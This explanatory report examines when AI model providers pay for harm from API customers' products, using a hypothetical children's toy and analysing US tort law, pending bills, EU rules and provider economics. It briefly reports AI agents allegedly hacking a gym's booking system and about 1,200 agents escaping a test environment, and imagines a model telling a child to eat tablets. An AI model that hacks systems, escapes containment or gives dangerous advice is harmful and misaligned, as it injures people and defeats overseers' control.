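# Liability for customers' conduct and small developers' access to AI models

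## Who sells access to AI models, who buys it, and what being cut off means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and charge outside developers to use them, according to the volume of use. A developer's software sends text, sound or pictures over the internet to the computers that run the model and gets a reply, through a connection called an application programming interface, or API. The developer does not receive a copy of the model. This arrangement lets the developer of a law firm's search tool or a talking toy use a model that the developer could never afford to train.

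This arrangement raises the legal question of whether a company that rents out a model should pay when a product running on it hurts somebody. A duty to pay would give the company a reason to police what people build with its models. It might also lead the company to stop dealing with small developers, who bring in little money and can cause as much damage as large ones. Banks faced a similar choice when governments held them responsible for payments through their clients' accounts, and many people say the banks responded by dropping small remittance firms and banks in poor countries.

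The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. The API customer is the firm or person who builds a product on the model, and the end user is whoever uses that product. These terms vary between documents. *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, a Center for American Progress policy report from early 2024, calls the provider a "developer" and the API customer a "deployer", as statutes often do. In the software trade, "developer" usually means the customer.

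API customers vary widely in size. Snap used OpenAI's technology to build My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. By its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million developers who had built something with its tools, most of them presumably much smaller than Snap. According to PitchBook (2026), more than 1,000 Anthropic customers had contracts above $1 million a year. A small API customer is one whose yearly payments are low compared with the cost of having a person check the customer, and whose assets could not cover a serious damages award. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, based on the company's share prospectus. A firm that spends $300 a month on Claude, Anthropic's model, would account for $1,800 of that.

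### One request, from a toy to the model and back

An imaginary two-person firm sells a talking rabbit for children aged four to eight. The rabbit contains a microphone, a speaker and a wireless chip. A six-year-old mistakes her grandmother's pink heart tablets in the bathroom cabinet for sweets and asks the rabbit whether they are nice.

The rabbit sends the recording to the firm's server, where software turns it into text. The server adds a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions written by the firm. Here the instructions are to play a cheerful rabbit and never leave a child's question unanswered. The server then attaches the firm's API key, a secret string that identifies the account, and sends everything to the provider. There the model produces a reply, and classifiers (smaller programs that sort text by type of risk) may score both the question and the answer. A question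 about sweets looks harmless. The model replies that pink ones usually taste of strawberry and that she should try some. The reply goes back to the firm's server, which could run its own filter, such as the free one OpenAI offers, before turning the text into speech. The rabbit speaks a second or two after the child did, without anyone at either company having read the exchange.

The child sees a rabbit, but she cannot see the system prompt, and her parents probably cannot either. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude to assume that users cannot see the system prompt unless the context suggests otherwise. It also tells Claude to assume that the "operator", Anthropic's word for the API customer, is not following the conversation live.

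The two-person firm knows the most about the product. It chose the model, wrote the instructions, decided to sell to four-year-olds, and can record conversations or recall the toys. The provider controls the model's training, the classifiers and the account. It handles every request but has little context. According to OpenAI's documentation on API data, the company keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Each request includes the system prompt, so a reviewer who opened the rabbit's logs would learn at once that the product was for children. But a reviewer might never open them, given that OpenAI's API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute in 2025. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

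The provider normally does not know who the end user is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks API customers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a scrambled code that stays the same for each user without revealing a name. OpenAI recommends these codes for products that individuals talk to, but does not require them. They matter a good deal to a small firm because they let the provider block one misbehaving end user, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains. Without them, the bad requests all seem to come from the firm, and the provider may block all of the firm's users.

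With OpenAI's approval, some customers can have their content left out of the monitoring logs if they take responsibility for making their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated checks that look for patterns across many of such a customer's requests. OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chose to share more. A two-person firm will most likely stay on the default logs. The provider can therefore look more closely at the toy maker than at a hospital or bank that has negotiated more privacy, even though hospitals and banks generally have more sensitive use.

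The chain often includes a fourth company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo notes, so the toy firm might rent Claude through its Amazon account and never deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* would still apply, because it covers customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and the end users of their products. Amazon and Anthropic would then both have a say in whether the toy firm keeps its access to Claude.

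### Who pays when the toy does harm

Suppose the girl swallows several tablets and survives with lasting heart damage. Her parents sue both companies, and a court puts the loss at $2 million.

Downstream liability is the provider's legal duty to pay for harm that arises through an API customer's product or conduct. It does not include the toy firm's own liability or the provider's liability for what its models do in its own tests. If a model breaks into a stranger's computers during an evaluation, for example, the provider has no customer to blame or cut off.

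A court could judge the provider under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The parents might argue that it ignored earlier complaints about the rabbit, or that it sold access for a children's product without testing how the model talks to children about medicines. The provider would respond with evidence of its testing and filters, and might win. Under strict liability, that evidence would not be enough, because the provider owes compensation even if it took reasonable care. The parents would still have to prove that the model's reply caused the injury and, in much of product law, that the product was defective. The difference matters for small customers. A provider can meet a negligence standard by taking precautions, at least if it can tell which precautions a court will accept. Under strict liability, precautions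 can reduce the number of accidents, but the provider still pays for those that happen.

Suppose the court then assigns 70 percent of the fault to the toy firm, for its reckless system prompt, and 30 percent to the provider. The firm has $40,000 in the bank and no insurance, so it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The provider pays $600,000, the firm pays its $40,000, and the family never receives the remaining $1.36 million. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole $2 million from either defendant, and it will collect from the provider because the firm cannot pay. The provider may then seek the firm's $1.4 million share from it, but will recover at most $40,000, so the provider bears at least 98 percent of the loss despite having 30 percent of the fault.

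Providers try to shift such losses by contract. Anthropic says that operators who accept its usage policies "take on responsibility for ensuring Claude is used appropriately within their platforms". A contract may also include an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. These terms give the provider little protection here, because the girl's parents never signed the contract and it does not stop them from suing the provider, and a firm with $40,000 can cover at most $40,000 of the provider's losses.

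Contractual caps on what a provider owes its own customers are uncertain too. Anthropic told prospective investors in a 2026 filing that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous AI agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which relays a Reuters report. It also said it is unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which could decide whether product law applies at all. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, and this warning concerns agents that act for users, not customers who build toys carelessly. Still, it shows that Anthropic does not regard its contracts as a complete defence.

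There is a serious argument for making providers pay at least part of such losses. If the provider owed nothing, the child in the example would get $40,000. The Center for American Progress urged Congress to reject a system in which at most one party is liable, and argued that the companies that build the models are well placed to reduce the risks.

### Why banks are the comparison

Anti-money-laundering and counter-terrorist-financing (AML) rules require banks to identify their clients, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. Banks that fail to do so can face heavy penalties. Checking clients is called customer due diligence, or "know your customer". Software companies have borrowed the latter phrase. OpenAI, for example, uses it when advising API customers to make their own users register and log in.

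Two kinds of bank client are much like the toy firm. One is a money transfer operator, which needs a bank account to send remittances, such as the $200 a cleaner in London sends her mother each month. The other is a bank that depends on a correspondent bank, often in another country, to make and receive payments for it. A small Caribbean bank needs one when its clients want to pay in dollars. In both cases, the bank providing the service handles payments for its client's customers without knowing much about them, and it risks a penalty many times larger than the modest fees it earns.

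De-risking means ending or restricting service to a whole class of clients instead of managing the risk of each. A bank is managing risk if it closes one remittance firm's account after finding forged records, but it is de-risking if it closes the accounts of all remittance firms, including those with spotless records. Banks did withdraw from many such clients in the 2010s, though how much anti-money-laundering (AML) rules caused this is disputed. The parallel with AI providers is imperfect because banks mostly feared punishment by regulators and prosecutors for poor controls, while a provider liable for its customers' conduct would also fear an injured family's claim for damages.

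### Refusal, termination and the milder limits

A provider that wants less exposure to the rabbit can refuse the firm an account or terminate the one it has, either of which cuts the firm off completely. OpenAI suspended a real maker of a talking bear in 2025. In an earlier version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic reserved the right to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. Throttling slows or caps a customer's requests but leaves the customer in business.

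Providers can also ban a use without cutting off the customer. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in the version effective from 23 March 2026, prohibit developers from using the API in any product aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. This excludes the toy rabbit, however careful its makers are, but they could keep their account and use the API for another product, such as a tool for accountants. Anthropic accepts products for minors but, in its guidelines for organisations that serve them, asks for additional safeguards, such as age verification. OpenAI directs developers whose applications serve minors to separate guidance on under-18s.

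A provider may withhold a particular model or version. OpenAI, for example, offers a less restricted version of its services for life sciences work only through a special access programme with its own criteria. A provider may also cap usage. If it allows a new account only so many requests a day, the rabbit can talk to a few hundred children rather than a hundred thousand, which also limits how many it can harm before somebody notices. Finally, the provider can add a surcharge for risky uses or make the customer pay for its own vetting, and a high enough price excludes the firm just as a refusal would.

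These measures overlap in their effects. Banning a company's only product cuts the company off even if its account stays open. A count of closed accounts would leave out that company, along with any company that read the terms and never applied.

### The claim in four links

The worry about small developers is a causal claim, and it needs each of these to hold:

1. The law exposes the provider to losses from what its API customers do.
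2. For some customers, that exposure exceeds what their business is worth to the provider.
3. The provider withdraws from those customers, by a cut-off or by one of the milder limits.
4. Harm or access changes as a result: fewer children get hurt, or fewer small firms can build, or both.

Each link can fail separately. A court might decide that the toy firm alone was at fault, in which case the provider would owe nothing. The provider might keep a customer who pays a few hundred dollars a month if inexpensive automated checks catch most of the danger, or if it expects some small customers to grow into large ones. The third link is the easiest to misread because providers also close accounts over stolen credit cards, hacking, export controls or a wish to hold back a competitor, and a closed account looks the same from outside whatever the reason. A withdrawal counts as evidence only if the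 provider's exposure to liability caused it.

The effect of being cut off depends on where the firm goes next. If it finds another provider within a day, little changes for the firm or for the children. It may also turn to an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that a provider can directly monitor and moderate use through an API, while many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, where there may be no outside monitoring. A toy rabbit that moved to such a model would still be on sale with the same system prompt, but no provider would be logging what it told the children.

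## How a customer's conduct becomes the provider's legal cost

When a product built on AI gives bad advice, the injured person usually seeks compensation from the company whose name is on it. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused the discount, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made it pay. The passenger didn't need to find out who had built the chatbot, because Air Canada could afford the refund. The parents of the girl who swallowed the heart tablets face a toy firm that has only $40,000, so their lawyer will look for a way to hold the provider liable.

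In the United States, a provider's liability for a customer's conduct falls under state tort law, the largely judge-made law of compensation for injuries. Courts have decided very few cases about rented models. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

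### The model as a defective part

A company that supplies a part can be liable when the finished product injures someone. Under the rule that many American courts follow, the claimant can win by proving either that the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or that the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into the product and the combination was defective. A supplier of a sound general-purpose part who did not help design the product is normally not liable, as when a steel mill sells steel that another company uses in a badly designed ladder.

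The provider will argue that its model, like the steel, is not itself defective. The parents will answer that a model is defective if it recommends unidentified pink sweets even when the system prompt identifies its users as small children. In many states they would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. They might point to a rival model that tells children to ask an adult before eating anything they find.

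Plaintiffs who bring product liability claims must first persuade the court that a model is a product. The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim against the app's developer go ahead. As UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, the court accepted that the app could be a product because her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

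Garcia had also sued Google as the supplier of the underlying technology. The judge let that claim proceed too, on the theory that Google was a component maker that had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. This is the closest an American court has come to the toy firm's situation, but the two cases are not very similar. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury heard the evidence. Google was also an unusual supplier, because Character's founders had worked on the technology as Google employees and Google later rehired them. A provider whose only contact with the toy firm is a monthly card payment is much less involved in the product.

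If liability depends on whether a provider took a substantial part in the customer's design, helping a two-person firm write a safer system prompt may increase the provider's exposure. Giving the firm only the documentation looks legally safer, though the resulting product would probably be more likely to cause harm.

If the provider loses on this route, it can usually ask the toy firm to pay its share of the damages, a claim lawyers call contribution.

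### Careless supply and careless supervision

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* cites Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo considers this harder than making a strict liability claim, particularly while there is no agreed standard for reasonable AI safety practice. He also expects negligence liability to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

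To show negligence in supply, the parents would have to prove that the provider knew or should have known that this customer was likely to use the model dangerously. The textbook example is lending a car to a drunk driver. To show negligence in supervision, they would have to prove that the provider had a warning, such as a complaint from another family, and kept serving the firm without acting on it. In either case, they must also prove that reasonable care would have prevented the injury.

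The provider's logs can hurt it in such a case, because the parents can argue that the system prompt alone was enough to expose a reckless children's product. The provider will reply that nobody can read every prompt from millions of developers, and a court may well agree. But a provider that does review its small customers by hand learns things about them, and it will find it harder to plead ignorance about a customer it reviewed and kept. (*Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court's decision on whether an internet provider must answer for subscribers' piracy, is a copyright ruling and does not settle injury claims.)

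The provider may still be liable even if the toy firm was itself reckless. Courts usually hold a defendant responsible for harm that came through someone else's foreseeable carelessness. They are more reluctant when the other person committed a deliberate crime, which lends some support to the warning LawAI, a legal research institute, gave US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. Under current negligence law, a provider may therefore be more likely to be held liable for harm caused by careless customers than by criminal ones.

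The claimant may not need to know what happened inside the model. Anat Lior of Drexel University, quoted in Axios, points out that a court can infer fault from the event itself when a self-driving car runs a red light. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Instructing the rabbit never to leave a question unanswered was such a choice.

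### When the customer cannot pay

Joint and several liability applies only if the parents first prove one of the claims above against the provider. It then determines how much of the toy firm's share the provider must pay, and the rules vary widely by state.

In the earlier example, the loss is $2 million, with 70 percent of the fault on the firm and 30 percent on the provider. In a negligence case in Florida, which has largely abolished joint liability, the provider would owe only its own share, $600,000. The result would generally be the same in Texas, where a defendant owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half the responsibility. California keeps joint liability for economic losses but makes each defendant pay only its own share of pain and suffering. If $1.2 million of the loss is medical bills and lost future earnings, a provider there would owe that amount plus 30 percent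 of the remaining $800,000, or $1.44 million. In a state with full joint and several liability, it would owe the full $2 million.

Contribution from the toy firm would barely change these sums, so the same accident, with the same fault, costs the provider anything from about $600,000 to nearly $2 million depending on which state's law applies. The provider has little control over where the rabbits end up. It has to cover the share its customer can't pay only where some joint liability survives; in Florida, the family bears that loss.

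### What an indemnity is worth

Providers' standard terms require more of customers than contribution does. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 obliged customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications, and capped OpenAI's liability to a customer at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over what the models produce, but that promise would not help the toy firm with a claim over a child's injury.

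To use the indemnity, the provider must show that the clause covers the parents' claim. If the court found the provider itself negligent, most states also require the clause to make clear that it covers the provider's own negligence. Even then, the provider can collect only what the customer is able to pay. If the customer were a solvent company with $5 million, contribution would return its $1.4 million share of the loss, while the indemnity could return the full $2 million and the legal fees. From the toy firm, the provider could collect at most $40,000 by either route.

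A law that voids indemnities would therefore cost the provider at least $600,000 with the solvent customer and nothing with the toy firm. It would make solvent customers less attractive to the provider without making judgment-proof ones any worse. Voiding indemnities and imposing joint liability thus affect small developers differently, although the same proposals often contain both.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, makes the case for voiding these indemnities in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in 2026. According to the bill's findings, leading AI developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto downstream companies that have little ability to test or safeguard the underlying model. The findings cite no contracts, but OpenAI's clause on customer applications fits the description. The complaint is strongest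 for a firm with, say, $300,000 and ten employees, which has enough money to be worth pursuing and could go bankrupt over a fault in a model it had no means to inspect. It is weaker in the rabbit example, where the firm chose the audience and wrote the reckless instruction. An indemnity limited to harm from the customer's own choices would resolve most of the complaint, but the model bill would not allow that either.

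### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) to create a federal right to sue over AI products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. An AI toy, such as a talking rabbit, has two makers, the toy company and the developer of the AI model, and much of the bill deals with which of them is liable.

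Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable, even if it had exercised "all possible care", for harm from a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, including when somebody misused the product in a foreseeable way. A careless design claim requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not attach that requirement to the strict liability claim, and courts would have to decide what makes a model defective under it. Harm includes physical, financial and reputational injury, so a provider could also be liable for harm from an accounting tool.

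Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use or makes a "substantial modification" to it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate and that alters the product's purpose, function or manner of use. A use that the developer intended is neither misuse nor a substantial modification. If the developer has not specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product.

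This gives a provider a reason to write narrow terms. Google's ban on products for under-18s would help it argue that the rabbit was outside the intended use and that the toy firm should be liable as a developer. Anthropic allows children's products with extra safeguards, so it would find that argument harder to make. Google could still be liable, because the exception to strict liability covers only harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, and the parents could also claim that Google had been careless in its design or warnings. Still, adding a line to a list of banned uses is easy, and a provider worried about this bill could do that long before it started closing accounts.

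On a first reading, section 302 is good for small customers. The judge must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is in court and solvent and the deployer has neither modified nor misused the product. A toy company that followed the provider's terms could be dismissed early, leaving the provider as the only defendant.

The bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, and it counts any software application that makes predictions or recommendations with machine learning as an AI system. The rabbit's own software arguably qualifies as an AI system. If a court treated the finished rabbit as the product in dispute, the toy firm would be its developer and would lose the protection.

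The second drawback is that the deployer assumes the developer's full liability when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A firm that switched to a foreign open model after an American provider cut it off might then be solely liable for that model's defects. The bill would let the firm seek indemnification from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent or unreachable company is worth very little. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would reduce this risk for firms using models from developers that comply.

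The bill's wording on shared fault contradicts itself. When both companies contributed to the harm, each "may be held jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused, but paying only for one's own portion is several liability. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits that limit and describes plain joint and several liability. In the rabbit case, several liability would come to $600,000, and joint and several liability to $2 million.

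Section 201 makes certain contract terms between developer and deployer unenforceable, including those that "unreasonably" limit liability for harm under the Act. A cap on what the provider owes the toy firm could be unenforceable for this reason. An indemnity is less clear, because the provider remains fully liable to the family and only recovers the cost from the toy firm afterwards. The provider would therefore argue that the indemnity is enforceable, while the toy firm would argue that making it bear the entire loss limits the provider's liability in practice.

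The risk from children's products would last unusually long. The four-year limit for suing does not start for minors until they turn 18, so a girl injured at six could sue until she was 22. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, including harm from products whose makers bought access at prices that did not account for this liability.

In mid-2026, the AI LEAD Act was still in committee, where it had been since the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50's legislative tracker entry *AI LEAD Act* (2025). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

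### Hacking agents, and cases with no customer in them

Two newer federal proposals concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as browsing and booking on their own. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, to make an agent's operator criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

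The standard for developers is close to negligence, which is stricter than the plan Hawley had described days earlier. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A provider could meet a reasonable-safeguards test with measures that cover all its customers at once, such as training a model to refuse to break into other people's systems. But Murphy has also raised the possibility of prison for executives, which a provider could not shift to customers by contract.

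A few days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

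A small API customer's product could easily expose both the customer and its model provider to a lawsuit. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another person's spot. If a two-person firm had sold him that agent, the gym could try to sue the firm as the agent's operator and the provider as the model's developer.

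The incidents that prompted these proposals were different. In the largest, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) covers the debate over whether hacking law, consumer protection law or a new statute should deal with such escapes. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and the Los Angeles Times reports that California sued the company over it in November 2026.

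No customer took part in that test. If California wins, OpenAI will pay however many developers it serves, so the judgment would give it a reason to test more carefully but no direct reason to drop a customer such as a toy company. Much of the 2026 argument about AI liability is about these escapes, so it is weak evidence about liability for customers' conduct, although a statute written in response to the escapes may also cover customers' agents.

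### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would settle most of the doubts in American law against the provider. A leading AI model would be a product even when delivered as a service, and its developer would be the manufacturer. The developer could escape that status only by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), prompt engineering and connecting the model to a document store would not count as substantial alterations. The toy firm customized the model only through a system prompt, so the provider would almost certainly still be treated as the manufacturer if something the rabbit said caused harm.

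The parents would still have to show that the model was defective. The court would consider, among other factors, the developer's testing, misuse safeguards, quality of documentation for downstream companies, and access controls and usage monitoring for API customers. Poor supervision of customers could therefore help the parents show that the model itself was defective. The developer would have to keep records for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against it.

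Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable. If the toy firm had rented the model through Amazon, Amazon could be sued as a distributor. The provider could seek contribution according to each party's causal role but could not enforce an indemnity. The family could still, in theory, demand the whole $2 million from the toy firm. In practice they would demand it from the provider, which would pay nearly everything the firm could not.

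The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is harsher in principle but would apply much less often. It would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophes, without proof of a defect. The thresholds include 100 deaths, 500 people with serious injuries or illness, and $1 billion of property damage. API customers, resellers and end users would owe nothing under this law but would remain liable under other laws. Indemnities would be void, and a developer could seek contribution only from other developers.

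The poisoning of one child is far below these thresholds. But the bill adds up deaths over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred unrelated deaths through fifty different products might qualify. A provider with millions of small customers would have to worry about the total harm involving their products. It would therefore have reason to avoid dangerous products, but no additional reason to avoid customers with few assets, such as the toy firm, because it could not recover anything from any customer under this law.

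Both texts are drafts for state legislatures to adopt. State lawmakers also have their own proposals. MultiState reports bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI, with some states proposing joint liability for developers and deployers and others offering safe harbours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

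### Where the White House stands

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House opposed holding AI developers responsible for third parties' misuse of their models. People make the same argument for this position as they do for other tools. A kitchen knife maker does not compensate stabbing victims, and a company that must pay for every crime committed with its product will restrict honest buyers too.

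By the autumn, senior figures were taking a different view. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that AI safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the common law is flexible enough for new situations, but Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

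The two White House positions are compatible if developers must pay for defects in their models but not for other people's crimes. The rabbit's answer about the pink tablets fits neither category, because the model roughly followed its instructions and nobody misused it in the criminal sense. A court applying Bessent's principle would still have to decide whether the provider or the toy firm "built" that answer. Relying on existing law leaves the decision to fifty state court systems, so a provider setting its terms today has to guess the result.

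### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios expects it to make compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software easier to get. The directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, under which the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not the purely financial and reputational harm that the AI LEAD Act would include.

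If the rabbit were on sale in Germany, the toy firm would be liable as the manufacturer for a defective rabbit, even if it had been careful. The model's provider would also be liable if the firm had built the model into the toy and a defect in the model had made the toy defective. But a component maker has a defence when the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The provider would rely heavily on the system prompt, which told the rabbit to answer every question a child asked. This defence may make European law less strict on providers than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which treats prompts as ordinary use.

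When both companies are liable, each owes the family the whole amount, and neither can limit that liability by contract. A company that pays can seek recovery from the other under national law, and the directive does not void indemnities between them.

The directive has a special rule for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a software component from a micro or small enterprise into its product cannot later pursue that enterprise if it has waived its right of recovery by contract. A carmaker could agree to this with a small supplier of navigation software, for example. The rule does not help the toy company, because it buys its component from a very large supplier.

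National law still governs claims based on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants obtain evidence and prove that an AI system's operator or maker had caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The table shows who would pay when a customer's product hurts somebody. News coverage of the two October 2026 proposals includes the liability standard but no rule on insolvency or indemnities.

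| Regime | Who pays first | Who bears the customer's insolvency | Do indemnities to the provider survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tort law, states with several liability | Each party at fault, for its own share | The injured person | Yes, subject to state limits |
| US tort law, states with joint and several liability | Any party at fault, usually the provider | The provider, if it is at fault | Yes, subject to state limits |
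| AI LEAD Act (bill) | The provider, unless the customer modified or misused the model | The provider or the injured person, depending on how courts read section 302 | Uncertain under section 201 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposal) | An operator that knew of the danger, or a developer without reasonable safeguards | Not reported | Not reported |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | The developer, even if it took care | Not reported | Not reported |
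| Future of Life Institute product liability bill (model text) | Any company that contributed, usually the provider | The provider, if its model was defective | No, but contribution remains |
| Future of Life Institute catastrophic harm bill (model text) | The provider alone | The provider, since the customer owes nothing under this law | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The product's maker, and the provider if its model was a defective component | The provider if it is liable, otherwise the injured person | Yes, between the companies |

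## How a provider decides whether a customer is worth the risk

A provider that may have to pay for accidents in its customers' products needs to know which customers bring in enough money to cover the risk. For one customer over one year, service is worthwhile if

*mR* > *F* + *qL*(1 − *r*)

Here *R* is what the customer pays in a year, and *m* is the margin, the share of *R* left after the cost of running the model. *F* is the yearly cost of checking and monitoring the customer. *q* is the yearly chance of a harm the provider must pay for, *L* is the size of that payment, and *r* is the share of *L* the provider recovers from the customer. Liability law mainly affects *q*, *L* and *r*. A rule that makes providers liable more often raises *q*, joint liability raises *L*, and an indemnity raises *r* if the customer has money.

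Dividing the right-hand side by *m* gives the break-even revenue, (*F* + *qL*(1 − *r*))/*m*, which is the least a customer must spend in a year to be worth serving.

### Three customers

These numbers are illustrative. Outsiders don't know what providers spend on checking a customer, and providers can only guess at *q* because courts have decided so few cases.

Suppose a small firm whose software drafts property listings for estate agents pays the provider $3,000 a year, half of which is margin. An automated check costs the provider $200. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm that costs the provider $5 million, none of which the firm could repay, so the expected liability is $50. That leaves the provider with $1,250. If the margin rate, check and risk were the same, the provider would break even on a firm spending $500 a year.

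If a person has to do the check by reading the system prompt, looking up the company and asking its owners some questions, the check costs $2,000. The provider then loses $550 on the same customer, although the customer's risk hasn't changed, and the break-even revenue rises to $4,100.

The maker of the talking rabbit also pays $3,000, but its users are small children, so we assume *q* is 1 in 1,000. The company's $40,000 in the bank would cover less than 1 percent of a $5 million loss, so *r* is practically zero. The expected liability is $5,000, and the provider loses $3,700 a year even with the cheap check.

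Finally, a large customer pays $3 million, costs $50,000 to check, has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and could repay 90 percent of the loss. The provider keeps this customer in every case, because it would still expect to make more than $1.4 million even if it recovered nothing after an accident.

| Customer | Margin earned | Checking cost | Expected liability | Left for the provider | Break-even revenue |
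|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small firm, automated check | $1,500 | $200 | $50 | $1,250 | $500 |
| Ordinary small firm, check by hand | $1,500 | $2,000 | $50 | −$550 | $4,100 |
| Small toy maker, automated check | $1,500 | $200 | $5,000 | −$3,700 | $10,400 |
| Large customer | $1,500,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $1,449,500 | $101,000 |

The large customer buys a thousand times as much as the toy maker but has the same yearly chance of causing a harm, so each of its requests must be far safer. A large toy company with the rabbit's accident rate per dollar of use would have about one $5 million accident a year. The provider would still make $950,000 if it recovered 90 percent of that cost from the company, but would lose $3.55 million if it recovered nothing. Size alone therefore doesn't help a company with a dangerous product, and the provider would keep the large one because it can pay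 for its own accidents.

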